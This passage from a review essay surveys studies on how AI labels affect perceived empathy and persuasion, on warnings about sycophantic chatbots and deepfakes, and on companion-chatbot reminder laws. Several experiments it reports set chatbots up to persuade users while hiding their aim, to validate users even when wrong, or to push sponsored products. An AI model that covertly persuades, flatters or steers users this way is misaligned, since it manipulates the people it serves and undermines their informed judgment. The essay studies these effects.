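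Even suspecting that AI was involved may change how people judge a reply. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, some participants believed without any prompting that AI had helped to write a supposedly human reply, and they rated it as less empathic. Their suspicion may have lowered the rating, or they may have become suspicious because the reply already seemed hollow. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) avoided this ambiguity by assigning the labels themselves in an experiment on medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, they report that people rated advice labelled "human + AI" as less empathic than advice labelled as human, by about as much as advice labelled as AI alone. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere as people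 come to assume that AI wrote all of them.

People also tend to choose humans over AI. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait much longer for a human reply, even when an AI could reply immediately. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Joshua Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether a human or ChatGPT would respond to them. According to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, they chose the human only 57% to 62% of the time.

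### When the label makes little difference

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, expected to find the same penalty for relationship advice but mostly did not. Participants rated advice to someone facing a possible break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the AI's advice scored higher for quality and for two of three kinds of empathy, whatever its label, and the label had no significant effect.

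But 288 of the original 931 participants could not correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and ratings of whether the author seemed to share the reader's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08.

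Festor and colleagues interpret their results as a challenge to earlier findings of a bias against AI, but the conflict is smaller than it looks. They counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.01, so the label's effects on the other two kinds of empathy in the second experiment, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.012, did not qualify. In the first experiment, average ratings were also slightly lower under the AI label than under the human label on all four measures.

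The participants also had less at stake, because they were judging advice about somebody else's relationship. Those in the studies by Yin and colleagues and by Rubin and colleagues had just described painful events of their own. People who aren't looking for comfort have less reason to mind that no person is offering it. The researchers had also picked the 50 AI texts that earlier readers found most human-like, and an AI label may put readers off such texts less.

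### Less fear of being judged

Some people may prefer to confide in something that cannot think badly of them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, September 2026) reports several experiments in which an AI label improved people's experience of support.

In one experiment, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a bookshop and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about how this made them feel, then all heard the same supportive message, which some believed came from a coworker and others believed came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI were less worried about being judged (3.00 compared with 3.45 out of 5) and less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found the same pattern when the supposed human was a stranger on a support hotline, so the effect did not depend on having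 to face a colleague the next day.

In later experiments, people told a chatbot based on GPT-4o about an unpleasant encounter they had really had. The researchers introduced the chatbot as either an AI or a trained hotline worker. Beforehand, participants in one experiment expected far less empathy from AI than from humans (2.77 compared with 6.18 out of 7). Afterwards, those who thought they had talked to an AI were more likely to say that its empathy had exceeded their expectations. On its own, this does not mean that they found it more empathic, because they had expected much less. But in another experiment, with 294 people, those who saw the AI label also thought that the support would do more to reduce their stress and anxiety (3.00 compared with 2.59), and felt freer to express negative emotions.

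Some participants may have seen through the deception, which could explain part of this. GPT-4o writes quickly and in a recognisable style, and those who suspected that their "hotline worker" was a machine may have felt cheated. This is a less likely explanation for the bookshop experiments, where people heard a recording. However, those experiments took place in 2021, when few people had confided in an AI, and the rude supervisor was imaginary.

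These results point in the opposite direction from Rubin and colleagues' but are compatible with them. Someone who believes that a chatbot has no feelings has less reason to think that it cares about her or that it disapproves of her. Her problem probably determines which of these matters more. After a bereavement, she may want to know that somebody cares, but if she has done something embarrassing, she may be relieved that nobody is judging her.

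### Are the lower ratings better founded?

An AI label usually makes people value a reply less, and it may make them put less effort into their own. The change is often a fraction of a point on a rating scale, and much of the social response remains. Students grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI, and people felt as heard by a chatbot as by a stranger when both were correctly labelled. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people benefited from talking about their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI.

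For some questions, the lower rating is the correct one, because people give it when they have more information. A participant who felt close to a fellow student because of a shared memory was mistaken, since the student and the memory were both invented. Knowing this would have given her good reason to feel less close. Similarly, a reader who wants to know whether anyone cares about her should give less weight to a chatbot's expressions of concern.

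For other questions, the label gives people no good reason to change their answer. Ruben and colleagues also found that participants rated the quality of the same medical information lower when it carried the chatbot label. Physicians' own replies received lower ratings when participants believed that a chatbot had written them. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found a similar effect with news. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. The label therefore made readers more suspicious without helping them distinguish true headlines from false ones.

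## Does an AI label reduce a chatbot's influence?

An AI label makes readers more suspicious of headlines, but it does not necessarily make an AI less persuasive, because people can think poorly of a message and still be persuaded by it. Researchers measure influence by comparing people's opinions before and after they read something or talk to a chatbot. They then test whether a label affects how much those opinions change.

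### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026. A week later, a European Union rule on telling people when they are talking to an AI took effect. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that contacted them on behalf of a campaign for that policy, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade people through facts and evidence without telling them that it was trying to persuade them.

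One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the label above and below the messages throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which named the position the chatbot would argue for, described its method and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot received no information about which notice a participant had seen.

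| | No label | AI-identity label | Label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move toward the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI-identity label made no difference to persuasion, while the intent disclosure cut it by about half. Compared with the label alone, the disclosure reduced the change in attitudes by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the disclosure wrote slightly more messages than the group with no label (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they had not simply lost interest. They reported silently arguing against the chatbot more often and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.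 They also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties against it.

About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure did not recall it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in. They cannot tell which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its goal might make people warier than learning only that it has one.

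The experiment also required everyone to stay for two rounds of messages. Outside a study, some people would close the window as soon as they read such a notice, and others would stop noticing it after seeing it many times. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before, so the 12.6 points are not typical of political topics.

An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the disclosure did not mainly protect people from falsehoods. Accurate facts can still mislead when someone selects them to support one side, but by reducing persuasion, the disclosure may also have kept some people from learning something true.

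### How to show that a label does almost nothing

An equivalence test, unlike an ordinary significance test, can distinguish a label that has no effect from an experiment that was too small to detect one. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their bounds at 3.7 points above and below zero, or about 0.15 standard deviations. After adjusting for the policy and for people's starting attitudes, they estimated that the AI-identity label changed persuasion by 0.06 points. (The raw averages in the table differ by 0.5 because the groups started from slightly different attitudes.) The estimate had a standard error of 1.23, which measures how much it would typically vary if they repeated the experiment. The distance from the estimate to each bound, in standard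 errors, is:

upper bound: (3.7 − 0.06) ÷ 1.23 = 2.96

lower bound: (0.06 + 3.7) ÷ 1.23 = 3.06

If the label changed persuasion by 3.7 points in either direction, an estimate this far from the true value would turn up in fewer than two of every thousand experiments. The data therefore rule out both a reduction and an increase of that size. The 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, leads to the same conclusion because it lies entirely between −3.7 and 3.7.

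The bounds were fairly generous, since a reduction of 3.7 points would be more than a quarter of the chatbot's whole effect, and many regulators would welcome it. But the confidence interval is much narrower. The largest reduction within it, 2 points, would be about a sixth of the effect. This is good evidence that the label's effect was negligible, rather than just a failure to detect one.

### Knowing compared with not knowing

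The label had little chance of reducing the chatbot's influence because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group that saw no label, 98% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. The experiment is therefore a fair test of labels on obvious chatbots, but it cannot show whether people are easier to persuade when they think their partner is human.

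Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on being labelled an AI. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two labels.

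The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured a model that left out both the partner's description and its conversational style by about 518,000 to 1. The ratio is so large partly because the rival model had six extra terms, for the description, the style and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be about 9 to 1.

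The description was also ambiguous, because nobody told participants that the expert was human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly took their partner for a person and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

The description did matter in a more recent experiment. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with people who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when participants believed they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI label to help by making the correction less embarrassing. Instead, participants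 found their partner less neutral and more threatening to their freedom when they believed it was an AI.

The deception was more thorough than in the earlier experiment, with backstories, delays and spelling mistakes. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and made no equivalent exclusion from the AI group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. The final human-label group had roughly 180 members. If the 87 had stayed in and not changed their minds at all, the group's average fall would have been about 9 points, and most of the gap would have disappeared. Ballot and colleagues checked that the excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but could not check how suspicious or persuadable they were.

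They suggest that people rely more on who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and that public opinion of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. Both explanations are plausible. The supposed humans also differed, and an "expert" may seem more likely than a student practising conversation to have an official position to defend.

An AI label is more often new information to people reading a written message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI was the author, so the AI label would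 have been new information to most readers. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average, whatever the label. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label ran from −1.7 to 2.0 points, which is consistent with the AI label reducing the shift by about a sixth at most. Compared with the human label, the reduction could be as large as 2.9 points. Among older readers, however, the message shifted support about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Calling the AI an "expert" may have weakened the label's effect.

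The three experiments suggest that believing a partner or author is an AI makes little difference to persuasion on most topics, though health may be an exception. None of them tested how people respond when they discover that a partner they have come to trust over months is a machine.

### Information about motives

The intent disclosure gave people a reason to think that the chatbot was presenting only one side. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found similar effects with much less information. They had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a language model set up to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that such models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

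The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48%. In one of the two experiments, some participants also read which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference. So people may not need to know a chatbot's exact instructions, as long as they consider that it may have some. Participants' trust in generative AI in general did not fall significantly.

The 48% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how the researchers combined their results. Measured in points, the average reduction was 2.1 out of 100, compared with 6.8 in the British experiment. Those 2.1 points are about a quarter of the average change without a warning, which was estimated at 8.4 points, though that estimate is very uncertain.

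People also resist a chatbot's arguments more when they are told it is politically biased against them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This version reduced persuasion by 28%, and participants who saw it wrote more and argued more. A milder message, which said that the models have biases but their developers try to correct them, reduced persuasion significantly less.

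In this case the warning made people worse informed, judging by the consensus among academic economists, as the researchers did. A warning about motives encourages people to resist the chatbot's arguments whether or not they are right.

Knowing about a chatbot's motive does not always help people resist its influence. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers chose a fifth of the catalogue at random to be sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When it actively promoted them, 61.2% did. Warning people about the promotion and labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce this share, which was 55.5% with the warning and labels.

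The label may still have reduced the chatbot's influence. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. A 12-point reduction would undo roughly a third of the effect of the chatbot's sales talk, but the label clearly left most of the influence in place.

People may also have less reason to resist a book recommendation than a political argument, because following the recommendation doesn't mean giving up a view they already hold. Most people browsing for a book want suggestions, and a sponsored one may suit them well. Some participants may not have connected the label with the advice, since on average they scored only 35% for identifying which books the chatbot had favoured, even with the labels on screen. When the researchers later explained the promotion in full, the share of people who kept their book instead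 of taking a dollar fell by 5 percentage points, including in the group that had already seen the warning.

### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict in their lives. The model was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that such flattery, known as sycophancy, makes people less willing to repair these conflicts.

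One group saw no notice. The others saw a banner above the chat stating either that the chatbot was an AI or that it was an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The longest version added that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). People who saw the warnings were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood, validated and cared for.

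Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between how people perceive an AI and how it influences them. The warnings lowered trust without clearly changing judgment, but the gap may be narrower than their paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's certainty that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. This is close to the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance, although only the effect on trust was statistically significant.

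The researchers had also decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The confidence intervals for people's certainty that they were right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment does not rule out a meaningful benefit. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is firmer for willingness to make amends after the longest warning, where any improvement was probably below 0.09. A small benefit is therefore possible, but the experiment would have clearly detected a warning that solved the problem.

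This experiment had no comparison group that talked to a chatbot that didn't flatter them, so it cannot show how much influence there was for a label to remove. It also measured intentions right after a single conversation, and some people may have apologised later.

A general warning may fail because people think it applies to others. Someone can accept that a chatbot flatters its users and still believe it is right about her argument with her sister. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them more confident in its advice.

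### Videos that people know are fake

A label on a fake video removes viewers' reason to believe what they see, which is much more important than telling them who made it. In Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. The researchers had made it by swapping one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, all participants rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

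In the second of three experiments, with 275 people, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with one. A control group, who saw a version in which background noise covered the confession, averaged −0.29. The warning therefore removed about 60% of the video's influence. Among people who were warned and agreed that the video was fake, 45% still judged Carter guilty and gave something in the video as a reason. Results were similar in the third experiment, which used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

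Some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story. Carter was fictional, so there was no real crime they could judge correctly or incorrectly, and they knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested whether discrediting the speaker makes a deepfake warning more effective. In two experiments with 1,250 participants each, people read statements about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who named a politician as the driver. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt but left it well above the level among people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the woman was a publicity seeker with fraud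 convictions. The warning and this attack on her character together removed only about half of the video's effect.

According to Spearing and colleagues, rejecting the accusation leaves people with an incomplete account of what happened. Someone drove the car, and the statements named only one suspect, so people may still blame that person. If so, a label would work better alongside a true account of the event. The warning also described the accusation only as "likely to be false", which gave viewers some reason to keep believing it.

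### Why influence survives

The simplest explanation is that an AI-identity label adds no information. This fits the British experiment, where nearly everyone already knew they were dealing with an AI, and it probably also explains why the plain label had no effect on users of the flattering chatbot. It does not fit the written policy messages, because most people who saw no label did not realise that an AI was the author, yet telling readers made no difference. It also does not fit the deepfake experiments, where the warnings gave viewers new information but only partly changed their judgments.

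Another explanation is that arguments persuade through their content, whoever makes them. Boissin and colleagues favour this explanation because GPT-4o's facts and evidence worked equally well under either description. It also fits the results of Gallegos and colleagues, whose messages relied on evidence and expert opinion.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent did reduce its influence, however, even though the chatbot was the same, so content can't be all that matters. People evidently also consider a speaker's motives, with good reason. Someone who knows that a campaigner has picked out the favourable facts should give them less weight, even if each is true, because she can guess that other facts were left out. Learning that the campaigner is a machine doesn't help her judge what is missing. This would explain why identity labels and intent notices have such different effects on political persuasion.

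Content cannot explain why the fake confession still influenced viewers, since it gave them no evidence once they knew it was fake. They seem to have had trouble setting aside what they had heard. People have the same trouble with ordinary false reports, so the effect may have nothing to do with AI.

The remaining possibility is that a chatbot influences people by making them feel understood. This explanation fits the flattery experiment best. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how understood they felt, and hardly changed their view of the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues cite similar findings from research on human flatterers, whose compliments affected people's behaviour even when people recognised them as insincere.

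But the experiment did not test whether feeling understood was the cause. Most people probably began the conversation thinking they had behaved reasonably, and the chatbot agreed with them. A warning that its agreement means little does not give them a reason to think they were wrong, or any information about how the other person saw the quarrel. They could therefore stay just as sure of themselves even if they felt nothing toward the chatbot.

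Researchers could separate these explanations by varying warmth and agreement independently. If a curt chatbot that agreed with users left them as sure of themselves as a warm one did, feeling understood would not be needed to explain the effect. If only the warm chatbot had this effect, and a warning still failed to weaken it, that would be much better evidence of a social influence that persists despite what people know.

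Only this last explanation involves a social response. Good arguments and uninformative labels would have the same effects if the text came from a leaflet or a search engine. So if a chatbot remains persuasive when labelled as AI, that alone is not evidence that people are treating it as a person.

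## Do reminders protect people who are attached to a chatbot?

A plain AI label barely reduced a chatbot's persuasiveness when people already knew it was an AI. But lawmakers require such notices partly to protect people who become attached to a chatbot or depend on it emotionally, and some laws make companies repeat the notice during long conversations.

### What the laws require

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems for dealing directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Companies must give this information by the first interaction, and the article does not require reminders after that.

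*Section 1702* (2025) of New York's General Business Law requires operators of AI companions to remind every user that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do so at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required only once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

California considered a similar rule. An earlier draft would have required operators to notify users at the start of each interaction and every three hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 243*. The version that passed, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human. Operators must always notify users they know to be minors, and must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that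 they should take a break. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, so cautious companies may notify everyone.

California has already replaced the rules for minors. *SB 1119* (2026), which the governor approved on 10 September 2026, deletes the three-hour reminder. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell children they are dealing with an AI and reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions". Default settings will also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. Operators that do not determine users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, though users can change the settings once the operator knows they are adults.

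SB 1119 sets no separate date for deleting the three-hour reminder, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the time limits that replace it. Under SB 1119 alone, California children would have neither protection during those six months.

China's rules respond to signs of dependence as well as to time spent using a service. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a draft from December 2025 that targeted addiction and other psychological harms. *Users who use personalized interactive services continuously for more than 2 hours* (GMT8 Press, 2025) reports that the draft called for pop-ups or similar reminders when people first used a service, logged back in or seemed to be relying on it too much. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that five agencies published the final Measures in April 2026. These may differ from the draft in detail.

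| Law | Who must receive a notice | When | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Anyone dealing directly with an AI, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | 2 August 2026 |
| New York, Section 1702 | Every user of an AI companion | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled, and all known minors | At least every three hours for known minors | 1 January 2026 |
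| California, SB 1119 | Children under 18 | "Periodically" during extended use | 1 July 2027 |
| China, December 2025 draft | Users of human-like AI services | At first use, at each new login, on signs of over-reliance and after two hours of continuous use | Final Measures: 15 July 2026 |

### How a reminder is supposed to work

The argument for reminders as protection is a causal chain. Some users forget or doubt that their partner is an AI, a reminder corrects them, and they then become less attached or less dependent. The average benefit is roughly the product of three quantities:

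benefit = share of users who have lost sight of what the chatbot is × share of those users whom the reminder corrects × fall in dependence among the people corrected

Suppose that 5% of users have lost sight of the fact that the chatbot is an AI, a reminder corrects half of them, and their dependence then falls by 0.4 standard deviations. The average benefit across all users is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. If 40% of users had lost sight of it, the average benefit would be 0.08. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reminder might help young children and have no measurable effect on adults.

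A reminder could also work just by interrupting people. *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the governor's announcement as reposted by Flack Broadcasting, lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". A pause gives people a chance to stop whether or not they learn anything from the message, so a pop-up showing the time would also give them that chance.

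In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo challenged the case for mandatory reminders in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Their opinion article draws on other research and does not test reminders itself. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts but argue that the evidence does not support the idea that reminders prevent attachment.

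### Do users forget that their companion is an AI?

Most committed users seem to know that they are talking to a machine. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. Users formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. They were drawn partly by qualities that people lack, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. In an interview for Kokal's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), Laestadius describes similar results from her earlier work with Campos-Castillo, in which Replika users began long-term friendships and romances fully aware that it was a chatbot.

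These interviews are good evidence that people can be attached and well informed at the same time, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many users are confused, since people who volunteer to discuss their AI companion have probably thought about what it is. Someone who correctly says in an interview that their companion is an AI may also not have that in mind during a long conversation late at night.

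UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes researchers who say that some users do not know that chatbots are not real. They suggest reminders within the chat as one change that could help. But a single clear notice at the start might have been enough for the women who mistook HeartBot for a human.

Knowing that a chatbot is not human also doesn't tell people whether it has feelings. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know it isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". This feeling could matter more for dependence than mistaking the chatbot for a person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research in which people who depended on Replika often felt they had to look after its needs and emotions. A notice that the chatbot isn't human does not contradict this belief, since animals such as dogs also need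 looking after.

Section 1702 of New York's law does not require companies to say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", although Campos-Castillo says the law also requires this in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026). A notice with that wording would at least address the belief that seems to keep some people looking after a chatbot. For children, SB 1119 instead requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

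### Would remembering make people less attached?

In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, people felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI than to one they believed was human. Someone who has talked to Replika for a year already knows it is an AI, so a reminder would not correct a mistaken belief. Ibrahim and colleagues' flattery experiment is closer to this situation because its chatbot was obviously an AI, and a plain label had no detectable effect. However, the participants had no history with the chatbot.

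Research suggests that people become attached to chatbots for reasons that a reminder would not change. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises several studies of companion users. In one that followed people over time, trust and self-disclosure deepened. In another, distressed, isolated people could become attached to Replika when it gave them emotional support and a sense of security. In a 2026 survey, people who used a companion more often were more attached to it, and attachment was associated with greater well-being but also with a less clear sense of who they were. If attachment has benefits as well as drawbacks, reducing it for everyone may not be a sensible goal.

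Researchers also disagree about what to call these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots. However, the studies do not establish psychological attachment in the full sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers say that involvement varies widely, so a law written for the most dependent users will reach many people who have no problem.

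*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The participants had not necessarily wanted a companion, so the trial shows little about people who seek one out and keep using it.

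One result from that trial gives some support for reminders. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like also reported that it had a larger effect on their dealings with other people. If a reminder made the chatbot seem less human-like, it might weaken this effect. But the researchers did not vary how human-like the chatbot seemed, and a larger effect isn't necessarily a bad one.

Giving up AI assistants for a time is a much stronger intervention than a reminder, so its effects give some idea of the benefit to expect from reminders. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (regression coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people went back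 to using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). The two-week group also spent more time socialising and saw more people in person.

Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of these participants. People who rely on a companion chatbot for comfort might benefit more from a break, or might suffer more. Still, if two weeks without any AI assistant had only a small effect on loneliness, an on-screen reminder every three hours is unlikely to do much for users like these participants unless it persuades them to stop.

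Users give other reasons for cutting back. According to UBC News, some relied less on chatbots after taking up writing, gaming, drawing or other hobbies, while building relationships with people helped most for those who were emotionally attached. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that the chatbot let conversations end naturally, give users control over what it remembers, and never express jealousy or distress when they leave. Nobody has shown that these changes reduce dependence either, but they address the support, shared history and apparent neediness that seem to build it.

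### Could a reminder make things worse?

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could even strengthen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or tell their classmates, and people tend to feel closer to someone they have confided in. Reminding them that the chatbot is not human might therefore encourage them to reveal more and become more attached.

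There is evidence for both parts of this argument. In Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, people worried less about judgment when they believed that support came from an AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes participants who expressed dependency after sharing problems with a companion chatbot and receiving its support. But the prediction about reminders is conjecture. People who already confide in a chatbot because it is an AI presumably remember that it is one. If a reminder gives them too little new information to weaken their attachment, it may also give them too little to strengthen it. The argument is strongest for someone who is hesitating to share a secret when the reminder appears.

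Their other main concern is distress. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people receive real support from a chatbot and are sad that it comes from something artificial. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a participant who felt sad about "venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. This person knew it was an AI without being reminded, so the example shows that this awareness can hurt, but not how much distress a reminder would add.

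People can also react badly when a companion changes. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when a company updates their companion's personality. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after the chatbot behaved very differently from what they expected. These cases concern the loss of a familiar character. A standard notice at the edge of the screen does not change the character, and users may learn to ignore it, as they do with cookie banners. If the companion itself interrupted a conversation to announce that it was not real, the situation would be much closer to these cases. Section 1702 allows a spoken or a written notice and does not specify which a company must use.

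The gravest risk they raise is that a vulnerable user, told that a companion cannot be reached in this reality, might think of suicide as a way to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. We cannot tell from one message whether a reminder would have strengthened or weakened that wish, but it is a good reason to test the wording of reminders carefully before showing them to people in crisis.

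UW-Milwaukee reports that the two researchers expect the risk to depend on the subject of the conversation, and to be higher when someone is lonely than during casual talk. If they are right, a fixed timer is a poor way to schedule reminders. China's draft, which called for a reminder when a user showed signs of excessive reliance, could trigger it at the worst moment. A message at that point might help more if it offered a way to reach a person.

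### Where the case for reminders is strongest

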